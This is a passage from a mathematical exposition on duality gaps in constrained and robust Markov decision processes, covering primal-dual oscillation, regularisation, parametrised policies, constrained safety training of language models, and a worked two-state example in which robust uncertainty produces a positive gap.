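If the gap is zero, every optimal policy maximises the Lagrangian at an optimal multiplier $\lambda^\star$. An optimal policy $\pi^\star$ has non-negative slacks, so $L(\pi^\star, \lambda^\star) \ge V_0(\pi^\star) = P^\star$, and $P^\star$ equals $D(\lambda^\star)$, the maximum of $L(\pi, \lambda^\star)$ over all policies $\pi$. Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) state this as a proposition in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* and stress that the converse fails, because other policies can maximise the same Lagrangian without being optimal or even feasible.

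The two-state system with known $p$ and a threshold of 0.2 is an extreme case. Every $x$, even the infeasible $x = 0$, has the same Lagrangian value at the best multiplier, so the multiplier does not determine which $x$ to use.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues give a similar example with three locations. An agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of $R_1$ and $R_2$, and otherwise as much time as possible in $R_0$, which it has to cross to get from one to the other. Choosing between the two available moves with equal probability solves the problem. If both multipliers are below 1, policies that maximise the Lagrangian spend half the time in $R_0$. If one multiplier is above 1 and larger than the other, they stay in the corresponding region forever. If both equal 1, every policy maximises the Lagrangian.

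Such ties are common. For any fixed multipliers, some deterministic policy maximises the Lagrangian, because an unconstrained finite MDP always has a deterministic optimum. Constrained problems often have only randomised optima, and then the maximisers at $\lambda^\star$ must include both deterministic and randomised policies. *Resilient Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Ding, Huan and Ribeiro, 2024) uses the established term "scalarization fallacy" for the mistake of expecting a standard algorithm to satisfy each requirement when all of them are combined into a single reward.

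The linear programme in the previous section avoids this problem, but it does not help learning methods that work only from sampled transitions and adjust the multipliers as they go.

### How the iterates oscillate

The simplest such method, dual descent, alternates two steps. It finds a policy $\pi_k$ that maximises the Lagrangian at the current multiplier, then updates the multiplier according to the slack:

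$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max\big\{0,\; \lambda_k - \eta\,(V_1(\pi_k) - c)\big\},$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. The multiplier rises after a violation and falls after a surplus.

Suppose $\eta = 0.5$ in the two-state system and the multiplier starts at 0.95. The maximiser is $x = 0$, which falls short of the threshold by 0.2, so the multiplier rises to 1.05. The maximiser is now $x = 1$, which overshoots by 0.2, so the multiplier returns to 0.95 and the cycle repeats forever. A smaller step keeps the multiplier closer to 1, but the policy still jumps between the two extremes and never comes near the solution $x = 4/9$.

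Many algorithms take a small gradient step in the policy instead of maximising fully. This does not remove the oscillation. We can rewrite the Lagrangian of the two-state system as

$$L = 1.8 + (\lambda - 1)(V_1 - 0.2).$$

Let $u = V_1 - 0.2$ and $v = \lambda - 1$, and suppose for simplicity that the algorithm can adjust $V_1$ directly. With step size $\alpha$, a simultaneous update changes $u$ to $u + \alpha v$ and $v$ to $v - \alpha u$, so $u^2 + v^2$ grows by a factor of $1 + \alpha^2$ at every step. The iterates spiral away from the solution until they reach the limits of $V_1$ or $\lambda$. Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, give the same calculation for general bilinear problems, where the eigenvalues of the update all have magnitude above 1.

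Calvo-Fullana and colleagues also ran a primal-dual method of this kind on the three-location problem, with 400,000 rollouts of ten steps each. Late in training, the multiplier for $R_1$ crossed 1 at about rollout 382,000, but the policy did not switch until about rollout 390,000 because it had to be relearned. The multiplier kept growing during this delay, so the temporary violations were larger than with full maximisation. The constraints still held on average.

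### Averaging, regularisation and optimism

Many convergence theorems give guarantees about averages. In the two-policy cycle above, the average values equal those of the solution, and averaging the two visitation distributions recovers the policy $x = 4/9$, as in the previous section. Drawing one of the stored policies at random before each run also works. However, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues point out that averaging the parameters of neural networks does not average their policies, so one may have to store the whole sequence of networks. Ding and colleagues object that good averages can hide violations by the individual policies, which matters when each run must be safe.

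Their first remedy is to regularise the problem by adding an entropy-like term that rewards randomness in the policy and a term $\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda^2$ for the multiplier, both weighted by a small number $\tau$. The regularised problem has a unique saddle point (a policy and a multiplier that are each best against the other), and they prove that the iterates converge to it at a sublinear rate. They also prove last-iterate convergence, meaning that with suitable settings the last policy comes as close as desired to an optimal one.

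For a fixed $\tau$ the method has a bias. At the regularised saddle point, the derivative with respect to the multiplier vanishes, so if the multiplier is positive and below its upper limit,

$$V_1(\pi) - c = -\tau\lambda.$$

The policy misses the threshold by $\tau\lambda$, which is about $\tau$ in the two-state system. Tightening the threshold in advance can compensate for this, and Ding and colleagues say that suitable tightening lets the last policy satisfy the original constraint exactly.

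Their second method is optimistic, which means it corrects each update using a prediction of the next gradient. The policy then converges at a linear rate, with the bound on the error shrinking by a constant, problem-dependent factor per step. A simple version replaces the current gradient $g_t$ with $2g_t - g_{t-1}$. In the game between $u$ and $v$ above, with $\alpha = 0.1$, the plain method increases the squared distance from the solution by 1% per step, while the optimistic version eventually reduces it by about 1% per step.

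### Making the multiplier part of the state

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues accept that the policy will keep switching, and make use of it. They train one policy $\pi(s, \lambda)$ that takes the multipliers as an input and maximises the Lagrangian for every $\lambda$. During operation the agent continues to update $\lambda$ from the rewards it collects, which changes its behaviour.

The multiplier then works as a memory, because as long as it stays above zero, it is proportional to the accumulated deficit in the constraint reward. In the three-location problem, a growing deficit in $R_1$ eventually pushes the multiplier for $R_1$ above 1, and the agent stays in $R_1$ until the deficit has shrunk. This memory lets the agent reach nearly the value of the best stationary policy without having to find the right action probabilities, although, as the previous section showed, memory cannot improve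 on that policy in a known environment.

The guarantee applies to long-run averages instead of discounted totals. Suppose that some policy exceeds every threshold by a fixed margin, that every $|r_i(s,a) - c_i|$ is at most $B$, and that the rewards collected between updates are unbiased estimates of the policy's average rewards. Then, with probability one, the average constraint rewards along a single run meet their thresholds in the limit, and the expected average objective reward is at most $\eta B^2/2$ below the optimum. In a larger simulation, the agent had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions of a square. All 100 test runs of 200,000 steps met these requirements.

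But the agent can violate a constraint for long stretches and make up for it later. This is acceptable for monitoring but not for avoiding collisions. It also works poorly with discounting, because late surpluses count for little. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) likewise adds a record of past constraint rewards to the state, and changes the reward by a bounded amount, which makes it possible to bound regret and violations. It contrasts this with a method by Sootla and colleagues, which assigns a reward of minus infinity once the record shows a violation, aiming to satisfy the constraint in almost every run.

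### Deterministic policies

In safety-critical systems, engineers may not want a controller to choose its actions at random. Requiring a deterministic policy can make the gap positive. In the two-state system, only $x = 0$ and $x = 1$ remain, and only $x = 1$ meets the threshold of 0.2, so the primal value falls from 1.8 to 1.6. At every multiplier, one of these two policies maximises the Lagrangian, so the dual value stays at 1.8 and the gap is 0.2.

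The same reasoning applies to any finite constrained MDP. Restricting the class to deterministic stationary policies never changes $D(\lambda)$, so the gap equals the value lost by giving up randomisation. The gap appears because averages of deterministic policies' visitation distributions usually belong to randomised policies. *Deterministic Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Continuous-Space Constrained MDPs* (Rozada, Ding and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work showing that finding the best deterministic policy is NP-complete.

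Rozada and colleagues show that the gap is zero again in continuous spaces if Slater's condition holds for deterministic policies and the problem is non-atomic, meaning that no single state has positive probability, either at the start or after any transition. In a non-atomic problem, deterministic policies attain the same set of objective and constraint value vectors as all policies do, and this set is convex. The visitation distributions of deterministic policies can still form a non-convex set, so the proof uses the values directly.

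A small change to the two-state system shows why continuous states help. Suppose the state also includes a random number, drawn afresh at each step and uniform between 0 and 1, which affects neither rewards nor transitions. A deterministic policy can then take $a_1$ in $s_0$ whenever the number is below $4/9$. Because the state supplies the randomness, this policy has the same values as the randomised policy $x = 4/9$.

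The assumption holds, for example, in a linear control system with Gaussian noise and a continuous starting distribution, but it does not solve the recovery problem, because many policies may still maximise the Lagrangian at the best multiplier. Rozada and colleagues therefore add penalties on large actions and on the multiplier. They prove sublinear convergence to a solution of the regularised problem, assuming among other things that the regularised action values are concave in the action.

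### Policies with finitely many parameters

A neural network can represent only some policies. Paternain and colleagues measure the quality of a parametrised class $\{\pi_\theta\}$ by how closely it can approximate any policy. They call the class $\epsilon$-universal if for every policy $\pi$ there is a parameter $\theta$ such that, in every state $s$,

$$\sum_a |\pi(a \mid s) - \pi_\theta(a \mid s)| \le \epsilon.$$

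(For continuous actions the sum becomes an integral.)

Small errors in the action probabilities accumulate over time, because the two policies gradually reach different states. At time zero the state-action distributions differ by at most $\epsilon$ in total, and every further step adds at most another $\epsilon$. The difference at time $t$ is therefore at most $(t+1)\epsilon$. Discounting and summing gives

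$$\sum_{s,a} |d^{\pi}(s,a) - d^{\pi_\theta}(s,a)| \le (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t (t+1)\,\epsilon = \frac{\epsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

From this Paternain and colleagues derive a bound on the dual value $D^\star_\theta$ of the parametrised problem:

$$P^\star \;\ge\; D^\star_\theta \;\ge\; P^\star - \big(B_0 + \|\lambda_\epsilon\|_1 B\big)\frac{\epsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

Here $B_0$ and $B$ bound the absolute values of the objective and constraint rewards, and $\|\lambda_\epsilon\|_1$ is the sum of the optimal multipliers for a slightly stricter problem, with every threshold raised by $B\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$.

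This bound is correct if values are multiplied by $1-\gamma$, which makes them averages. However, the paper defines values as discounted totals, and its proof omits the factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ that turns a visitation distribution into a total. For totals, both the bound and the shift in the thresholds need $\epsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$.

The printed bound fails in the following example. Suppose one state gives a reward of 1 per step, and one of its two actions leads permanently to a state with no reward. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a policy that never takes this action has value 100. If every policy in the class takes it with probability at least 0.0005, then $\epsilon = 0.001$ and the best value in the class is about 95.3, a loss of about 4.7. With a constraint that never binds, the printed bound allows a loss of at most 0.1, while the corrected bound allows 10.

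The theorem compares the parametrised dual value with the unrestricted optimum $P^\star$. The duality gap inside the class is a different quantity, $D^\star_\theta - P^\star_\theta$, where $P^\star_\theta$ is the best value among feasible policies in the class. It satisfies the same corrected bound, provided that the stricter problem still meets Slater's condition:

1. Write $\delta = \epsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$, raise every threshold by $B\delta$, and take the best unrestricted policy for these stricter thresholds. By the sensitivity bound from the previous section, its value is at least $P^\star - \|\lambda_\epsilon\|_1 B\delta$.
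2. Some policy in the class has constraint values within $B\delta$ of it, so this policy meets the original thresholds. Its objective value is lower by at most $B_0\delta$.
3. Hence $P^\star_\theta \ge P^\star - (B_0 + \|\lambda_\epsilon\|_1 B)\delta$. Since $D^\star_\theta$ lies between $P^\star_\theta$ and $P^\star$, the gap cannot exceed $(B_0 + \|\lambda_\epsilon\|_1 B)\delta$.

The loss vanishes as $\epsilon$ goes to zero, but the guarantee can be weak. With $\gamma = 0.99$, rewards between 0 and 1, a multiplier of 1 and $\epsilon = 0.001$, the bound on the loss is 20, while the largest possible value is 100. Paternain and colleagues also concede that most networks in use are not universal in this sense, because they output only the mean of a distribution and sometimes its variance.

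The effect was tested on a grid where an agent must cross one of two bridges to reach a goal, and must avoid the shorter, unsafe one with 99% probability. The gap grew when neighbouring cells were merged so that the policy had to act the same way throughout each merged group. With the coarsest merging, the agent could not learn a successful policy.

### Constrained training of language models

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to produce responses that score highly under a reward model fitted to human preferences. Constrained versions maximise helpfulness while requiring a minimum expected score for safety. The usual formulation treats the prompt $x$ as the state and the whole response $y$ as a single action, so there are no transitions. It also subtracts from the objective $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the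 policy $\pi$ has moved from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

If $\pi$ may be any distribution over responses, the expected scores are linear in $\pi$ and the KL term makes the objective strictly concave. Ordinary convex duality then gives a zero gap under Slater's condition. With $S_\lambda = r_0 + \sum_i \lambda_i (r_i - c_i)$ as the combined reward, the Lagrangian has a single maximiser,

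$$\pi_\lambda(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\big(S_\lambda(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

There are no ties, so the policy $\pi_\lambda$ at the optimal multiplier solves the constrained problem. *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (2024) uses the resulting closed form of $D(\lambda)$ to find the multiplier first, which leaves one unconstrained training problem.

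An actual model can only approximate $\pi_\lambda$, and the problem is no longer concave in the model's parameters. *Alignment of large language models with constrained learning* (2025) points out that the one-shot approach therefore need not be optimal for the model being trained. The paper's method alternates between training the model at fixed multipliers and updating the multipliers. Its bound on the difference between the unrestricted primal value and the parametrised dual value is linear in the model class's approximation error, but the errors in the trained policy's reward and constraint values scale with the square root of that error.

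The square root comes from the KL term. At a fixed multiplier, the Lagrangian value of any policy $\pi$ falls short of the maximum by exactly $\beta$ times the average KL divergence of $\pi$ from $\pi_\lambda$. By Pinsker's inequality, if the shortfall is $\delta$, the average total difference in response probabilities is at most $\sqrt{2\delta/\beta}$. At $\beta = 0.05$, this bound allows a difference of 0.2 even when the shortfall is 0.001, so a policy with a nearly optimal Lagrangian value can still violate the constraint noticeably.

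Other methods update the model and the multipliers together. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) does this with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on preference pairs without a separate reinforcement learning stage. It bounds the loss in reward and the constraint violation, but leaves parametrised policies to future work because the problem can then be non-convex.

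Li and colleagues want the last iterate to converge, since developers deploy the final model and not an average over training. Their optimistic method converges linearly to the solution for unrestricted distributions. For parametrised policies, they prove convergence to a neighbourhood of the solution, assuming bounded rewards, a reference model that gives every response positive probability, Slater's condition within the policy class, and log-probabilities that change smoothly with the parameters. The size of the neighbourhood depends on the sampling and numerical errors in each update, whereas the $\epsilon$ of Paternain and colleagues measures what the class can represent.

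Their case against plain primal-dual updates depends at least partly on the step sizes. In a toy problem with two responses, with rewards 1 and 0, the constraint limits the probability of the first response to 0.3. The reference model already gives it this probability and is optimal. With $\beta = 0.05$ and step sizes of 0.6, the plain method oscillates while the optimistic one converges. But linearising the simultaneous plain updates around the solution shows that they converge locally when the two step sizes are equal and below about 0.24.

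The experiment on a language model with seven billion parameters has a similar limitation. Li and colleagues deliberately chose step sizes large enough to make the plain method unstable. The optimistic method scored better on helpfulness and safety, as judged by the same kind of proxy models that guided training. This is evidence that the optimistic method tolerates larger steps, but a carefully tuned plain method might do as well.

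## How worst cases break the convexity argument

The proof of a zero gap relies on two properties of a known environment. With fixed multipliers, the Lagrangian is the value of a single combined reward, minus a constant. Also, the average of two policies' visitation distributions is always the visitation distribution of some stationary policy. Neither property is guaranteed to hold when we replace ordinary values with robust ones.

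### A sum of worst cases

Robust values involve a separate minimisation for each reward, and a sum of minima can be smaller than the minimum of the sum:

$$\min_{P} V_0(\pi,P) + \lambda \min_{P} V_1(\pi,P) \;\le\; \min_{P} \big( V_0(\pi,P) + \lambda V_1(\pi,P) \big).$$

For $\lambda > 0$, the two sides are equal only if a single kernel is worst for both rewards. Wang and colleagues give this as the reason the robust Lagrangian has a much more complicated shape than the ordinary one.

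In the two-state system, let $\gamma = 0.5$ and write $q = 1-p$ for the probability that action $a_1$ leads from $s_0$ to $s_1$. Suppose that $q$ can lie anywhere between 0.25 and 0.75. The values are

$$V_0(x,q) = \frac{4}{2+xq}, \qquad V_1(x,q) = \frac{2xq}{2+xq}.$$

A larger $q$ means more time in $s_1$, which lowers the objective and raises the constraint value. The worst case for the objective is therefore $q = 0.75$ and the worst case for the constraint is $q = 0.25$, which gives

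$$\widetilde V_0(x) = \frac{16}{8+3x}, \qquad \widetilde V_1(x) = \frac{2x}{8+x}.$$

A policy that always takes $a_1$ has robust values of about 1.455 and 0.222, which add up to 1.677. But the two rewards add up to 1 at every step, so under any single kernel the two values add up to 2. The robust total is 0.323 lower because the two worst cases use different values of $q$, which cannot both hold at the same time.

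Robust value iteration does not in general solve the Lagrangian problem, even when the multiplier is fixed. It finds the best robust value of a single reward by applying the robust recursion repeatedly, with a maximum over actions at each state. The Lagrangian instead uses the weighted sum of two robust values, which can differ from the robust value of the combined reward. At $\lambda = 1.5$ the combined reward is 1 in $s_0$ and 1.5 in $s_1$, and its robust value is 2 for $x = 0$ and 2.11 for $x = 1$, so robust value iteration chooses $x = 1$. The weighted sum of the two robust values is 2 for $x = 0$ but only 1.79 for $x = 1$, so the Lagrangian is higher at $x = 0$. *Efficient Policy Optimization in Robust Constrained MDPs with Iteration Complexity Guarantees* gives the same warning about robust value iteration with a fixed multiplier.

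By the inequality above, the maximum for the combined reward, minus $\lambda c$, is still an upper bound on the maximum of the Lagrangian, but the dual problem uses the maximum of the Lagrangian itself.

### A non-convex set of visitation distributions

Wang and colleagues write that they at first expected the robust problem to have a zero duality gap, given the existing results on constrained and on robust MDPs. They then found that the robust visitation distributions of a robust MDP can form a non-convex set (Lemma 1).

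The proof uses a $\delta$-contamination uncertainty set. At each step the system follows a nominal kernel with probability $1-\delta$, and with probability $\delta$ an adversary chooses the next state. Under the worst kernel, the adversary always chooses the state with the lowest robust value. This state can depend on the policy, and the example relies on this dependence.

There are three states, and the system starts in state 1. Without contamination it moves as follows:

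- In state 1, action $a$ gives a reward of 0 and leads to state 2.
- In state 1, action $b$ gives a reward of 2 and leads to state 3.
- States 2 and 3 each give a reward of 1 and lead back to state 1.

Let $y$ be the probability of taking action $a$ in state 1. States 2 and 3 have the same robust value, since they have the same reward and the same successor. Subtracting the recursion for state 2 from the one for state 1 cancels the contribution of the jumps and leaves

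$$\big(1 + \gamma(1-\delta)\big)\big(\widetilde V(1) - \widetilde V(2)\big) = 1 - 2y.$$

If $y$ is above one half, state 1 is the worst state, so the adversary sends every jump there. If $y$ is below one half, it sends every jump to state 2 or 3. If $y$ equals one half, the three states tie, and any distribution of the jumps gives the same value.

Wang and colleagues compare the policies $y = 1$ and $y = 0$. The visitation distributions printed in their appendix leave out the jumps and are those of the nominal kernel, so the argument needs checking with $\delta$ restored. The share of state 1 is then $1/(1+\gamma(1-\delta))$ for every $y$ above one half, and $(1-\gamma\delta)/(1+\gamma(1-\delta))$ for every $y$ below it. With $\gamma = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.2$ the numbers are these:

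| | State 1, action $a$ | State 1, action $b$ | States 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy $y = 1$ | 0.714 | 0 | 0.286 |
| Policy $y = 0$ | 0 | 0.643 | 0.357 |
| Average of the two rows | 0.357 | 0.321 | 0.321 |
| Policy $y = 10/19$ | 0.376 | 0.338 | 0.286 |

Dividing the average by its total in state 1 gives $y = 0.357/0.679 = 10/19$, so only the policy with this $y$ could produce the average. Since $10/19$ is above one half, all the jumps under this policy land in state 1, but the average requires half of them to land elsewhere. The last row shows what this policy produces.

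The same thing happens at every other weight on $y = 1$ between 0 and 1, except $(1-\gamma\delta)/(2-\gamma\delta)$. At that weight, the division gives exactly $y = 1/2$, and the tie lets the adversary split the jumps as required. So the set is non-convex and the lemma is correct. Wang and colleagues use a weight of one third, which works unless $\gamma\delta = 1/2$, because one third is then the exceptional weight. In that case, any other weight between 0 and 1 would work.

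Ma and colleagues credit Ghosh (2024) with the related observation that the standard proof needs a policy whose visitation distribution is the average of two others, and that such a policy may not exist in the robust problem. They illustrate this with an equation that keeps the kernel fixed, but under a fixed kernel the policy does exist. It may not exist when each visitation distribution comes from its own worst kernel.

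These observations block a proof, but neither gives an example of a gap. The three-state system has one reward and no constraint, so it has no Lagrangian. Wang and colleagues therefore say only that strong duality "may not hold" for robust constrained problems.

### One average, two policies

The two-state system fails for a different reason, which the following calculation isolates. The calculation uses only formulas from Ma and colleagues, but it does not appear in their paper or in Wang and colleagues.

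In this system, the worst kernel for the objective is $q = 0.75$ for every policy. The robust visitation distributions for the objective are therefore the ordinary visitation distributions of one known environment, and they form a convex set. The same is true for the constraint, with $q = 0.25$. So the non-convexity in Lemma 1 does not occur here.

Now try to repeat the convexity proof. Take the policies $x = 0$ and $x = 1$ and average their visitation distributions with equal weights. Under a known $q$, dividing the average by its total in $s_0$ gives the stationary policy

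$$x = \frac{2}{4+q}.$$

This formula contains $q$ because the weights in the average depend on how often each policy visits $s_0$, which $q$ affects. The formula gives $x = 8/19 \approx 0.421$ under the objective's worst kernel and $x = 8/17 \approx 0.471$ under the constraint's worst kernel.

| | Robust objective value | Robust constraint value |
|---|---|---|
| Policy $x = 0$ | 2 | 0 |
| Policy $x = 1$ | 1.455 | 0.222 |
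| Average of the two rows | 1.727 | 0.111 |
| Policy $x = 8/19$ | 1.727 | 0.100 |
| Policy $x = 8/17$ | 1.700 | 0.111 |

The objective falls and the constraint value rises as $x$ grows. Matching the average objective requires $x \le 8/19$, and matching the average constraint value requires $x \ge 8/17$, so no stationary policy can match both.

The proof for a known environment used a single averaged policy for the objective and all the constraints, but in the robust case each reward has its own averaged policy. *Efficient Policy Optimization* attributes the failure of strong duality to worst kernels that differ between policies, as they do in the three-state system. In the two-state system, the worst kernels differ between rewards instead, and this is enough to make strong duality fail.

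The perturbation function, which gives the best robust objective value at each threshold, is not concave. Its value is 2 at threshold 0 and $16/11 \approx 1.455$ at threshold $2/9$, so concavity would require a value of at least 1.727 at the midpoint $1/9$. The best policy there, $x = 8/17$, achieves only 1.7, so the duality gap at this threshold is at least 0.027.

### What has to be concave

So a robust constrained problem can have a gap even when the robust visitation distributions for each reward form a convex set. The gap can also be zero when the set is not convex. Suppose the policy with the highest robust objective value satisfies every constraint. Then $D(0)$, the best Lagrangian value with all multipliers at zero, equals the primal value. The dual value is at most $D(0)$ and at least the primal value, so the gap is zero, whatever the shape of any set of visitation distributions.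 For example, adding a non-negative constraint reward with a threshold of 0 to the three-state system gives a problem with a non-convex set and no gap.

With one constraint, each policy produces a pair of robust visitation distributions, one for the objective and one for the constraint. If the set of these pairs were convex, the five-step proof for known environments would work without changes. In a known environment the two distributions are identical, so it is enough that the set of visitation distributions is convex. In the two-state system, the pairs trace a curve as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, and the midpoint between the ends of the curve is not on it, so the set of pairs is not convex.

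Even that would be more than the proof needs, because its final step uses only the concavity of the perturbation function. Ma and colleagues locate the failure at this step, writing that model uncertainty "breaks the Fenchel-Moreau condition". For a zero gap at one threshold, the function only has to equal its concave envelope there, as it does in the earlier toy case with the threshold moved to 0.

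Concavity is guaranteed if the same kernel is worst for every reward and every policy, because the robust problem is then an ordinary constrained MDP with that kernel. The two-state system would meet this condition if the constraint, like the objective, rewarded time spent in $s_0$, since $q = 0.75$ would then be the worst case for both. The conflict arises because the two rewards move the worst-case $q$ in opposite directions.

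### Duality between the agent and the environment

Papers on robust MDPs also use the term "strong duality" for something else. With a single reward and no constraints, it can mean that

$$\max_{\pi} \min_{P \in \mathcal{P}} V(\pi,P) = \min_{P \in \mathcal{P}} \max_{\pi} V(\pi,P).$$

On the left, the agent commits to a policy and then faces the worst kernel for it. On the right, the environment commits to a kernel and the agent responds with the best policy for that kernel. The right side is always at least as large as the left, because there the agent knows the kernel before choosing a policy. The equation contains no constraint multipliers.

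Equality holds if the uncertainty set is $s$-rectangular, convex and closed. This takes some work, because the value is generally not concave in the policy, nor convex in the kernel. Grand-Clément deals with the problem by applying Sion's theorem, a general result on when a maximum and a minimum can swap places, to one state at a time. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Let $v$ be the solution of the robust recursion in which the agent also maximises over action probabilities at each state: $v(s) = \max_{\pi_s} \min_{P_s} \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\big(r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s')\big)$.
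2. With $v$ held fixed, the expression is linear in the action probabilities at $s$ and linear in the transition probabilities out of $s$. The maximum and minimum can therefore swap, and each state has action probabilities $\pi^\star_s$ and transition probabilities $P^\star_s$ that are best against each other.
3. Because the set is rectangular, the choices $P^\star_s$ for the separate states combine into a single kernel $P^\star$ in $\mathcal{P}$.
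4. The policy $\pi^\star$ earns at least $v(s)$ from each state $s$ under every kernel, and no policy earns more than $v(s)$ under $P^\star$. Both sides of the equation therefore equal the average of $v$ over the starting states.

The last step also covers policies with memory, since memory has no advantage under the known kernel $P^\star$, so a stationary policy is optimal among all policies. *Dynamic Programming—Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, Si and Wang, 2024) presents the existence of a stationary optimal policy as a consequence of this form of strong duality. If the uncertainty set is $(s,a)$-rectangular, the optimal policy can also be deterministic.

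Convexity of the set is essential. In the earlier example with a good and a bad state, $p$ was either 0 or 1, and one of the two actions always led to the good state. At $\gamma = 0.5$, an agent who knows $p$ earns $2/3$, but a stationary policy can guarantee only $1/3$. With memory, an agent can guarantee $5/12$ by tossing a coin once, seeing where the action leads, and then acting on that knowledge. If $p$ may be anything between 0 and 1, the environment can choose $p = 1/2$. Learning then doesn't help the agent, and both sides of the equation are $1/3$.

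The equation can also fail when the set is convex but not rectangular. Suppose an agent chooses between two games, left and right. Each consists of two attempts, and a single success wins an undiscounted prize of 1. An attempt succeeds with probability $p$ in the left game and $1-p$ in the right one, and the same unknown $p$ between 0 and 1 governs all attempts. If the environment commits first, its best choice is $p = 1/2$, and the agent wins with probability $3/4$. If the agent commits first and goes left with probability $y$, its chance of winning is $1-y$ when $p = 0$ and $y$ when $p = 1$, so it cannot guarantee more than $1/2$. The third step fails because choosing the worst $p$ separately for each attempt would give a kernel outside the set.

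Grand-Clément and colleagues also give a non-rectangular example in which this duality fails. Their main theorem explains why rectangular sets are so common. If rewards may depend on the next state, only $s$-rectangular and $(s,a)$-rectangular sets allow dynamic programming, the state-by-state recursion, to evaluate policies in general. If the set has no structure, even finding the worst case for one given policy is NP-hard.

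The two-state system satisfies all the conditions for duality between agent and environment. Both sides equal 2 for the objective alone and $2/9$ for the constraint alone. But the system still has a Lagrangian gap, because the Lagrangian contains two minimisations and only one policy. One can picture two copies of the system, one with the objective reward and $q = 0.75$, and the other with the constraint reward and $q = 0.25$. The agent starts in one of them at random. If it could see which copy it was in, it would choose $x = 0$ in the first and $x = 1$ in the second, and the state-by-state argument would apply, but a policy for the original problem has to behave the same way in both.

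Stationary policies therefore also lose the guarantee they have in the unconstrained robust problem. *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust CMDP* (2025) notes that Markovian policies, whose action probabilities depend only on the current state and time, can be suboptimal under robust constraints even if the uncertainty set is rectangular. In the two-state system, consider a policy that picks its first action by a fair coin toss and repeats that action on every later visit to $s_0$. Under any kernel, it behaves like $x = 0$ with probability 1/2 and like $x = 1$ otherwise. Its robust values are therefore 1.727 and 0.111, the averages that no stationary policy could reach.

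## A two-state problem with a positive gap

The comparison at the end of the last section shows that the duality gap of the two-state system is at least 0.027 when the threshold is 1/9. The system is small enough to calculate the gap exactly at every threshold. Ma and colleagues did this in general form in their Theorem 3.1, which they present as the answer to an open question, whether strong duality holds for robust constrained MDPs. Their conclusion is right, but they report the wrong gap because they evaluated their formulas at a threshold that no policy can meet.

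As before, the discount factor is 0.5 and $q$, the probability that $a_1$ leads from $s_0$ to $s_1$, lies between 0.25 and 0.75, so a policy that takes $a_1$ with probability $x$ has the robust values

$$\widetilde V_0(x) = \frac{16}{8+3x}, \qquad \widetilde V_1(x) = \frac{2x}{8+x}.$$

### The frontier

To find the frontier, we need the best objective value at each level $u$ of the constraint value. The objective falls and the constraint value rises as $x$ grows, so the best policy for level $u$ reaches it exactly. Solving $2x/(8+x) = u$ gives $x = 8u/(2-u)$, and substituting this into the objective gives

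$$f(u) = \frac{2-u}{1+u} = \frac{3}{1+u} - 1, \qquad 0 \le u \le \tfrac{2}{9}.$$

The upper limit of $2/9$ is the robust constraint value of the policy $x = 1$. The second derivative of $f$, $6/(1+u)^3$, is positive, so the frontier is strictly convex. With a known kernel the frontier was the straight line $V_0 = 2 - V_1$, which is concave but not strictly concave, so any convex bend in it produces a gap.

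The bend arises because the two worst cases respond differently to $x$. Near $x = 0$, each unit gained in constraint value lowers the objective by 3 units, the ratio of 0.75 to 0.25. As $x$ grows, the system spends less time in $s_0$, so further increases in $x$ have less effect on either value. The effect weakens faster for the objective, whose worst case is $q = 0.75$, than for the constraint, whose worst case is $q = 0.25$, because the system leaves $s_0$ more often at the higher $q$. By $x = 1$, each unit gained in constraint value lowers the objective by only about 2 units.

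### The primal and dual values

At a threshold of $1/9$, these formulas give the policy $x = 8/17 \approx 0.471$ and the primal value $17/10 = 1.7$ from the previous section.

For the dual value, write the Lagrangian in terms of the constraint value $u$ instead of $x$:

$$L(u,\lambda) = \frac{3}{1+u} - 1 + \lambda\Big(u - \frac{1}{9}\Big).$$

For a fixed multiplier this is a strictly convex function plus a linear one, so it is strictly convex, and a strictly convex function on an interval takes its maximum only at an end. The ends are $u = 0$, where $x = 0$, and $u = 2/9$, where $x = 1$. Hence

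$$D(\lambda) = \max\Big\{\, 2 - \frac{\lambda}{9},\;\; \frac{16}{11} + \frac{\lambda}{9} \,\Big\}.$$

One expression falls with $\lambda$ and the other rises, so the minimum is where they meet. Setting them equal gives $2\lambda/9 = 6/11$, so $\lambda = 27/11 \approx 2.45$, and the dual value is $2 - 3/11 = 19/11 \approx 1.727$. The duality gap is

$$\frac{19}{11} - \frac{17}{10} = \frac{3}{110} \approx 0.027.$$

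This equals the lower bound from the previous section. The touching line meets the attainable set at the two ends of the frontier, and the optimal policy lies where the frontier dips below that line.

The policy $x = 1$ satisfies the constraint with a margin of $1/9$, so Slater's condition holds and the gap is not caused by a barely feasible constraint. Mukhopadhyay et al. (2026) show that a gap can also arise without uncertainty about the kernel, when the constraint limits the highest cost along a trajectory instead of an expected total. The usual proof of a zero gap does not apply in that case because a visitation distribution does not determine the highest cost.

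### Which policies the Lagrangian selects

The gap of 0.027 is only 1.6% of the primal value, but the policies that maximise the Lagrangian are a bigger problem. Below $\lambda = 27/11$ the only maximiser is $x = 0$, which never visits $s_1$ and so violates the constraint. Above $27/11$ the only maximiser is $x = 1$, which has twice the required constraint value. At $27/11$ the two tie, and $x = 8/17$ is not a maximiser for any $\lambda$.

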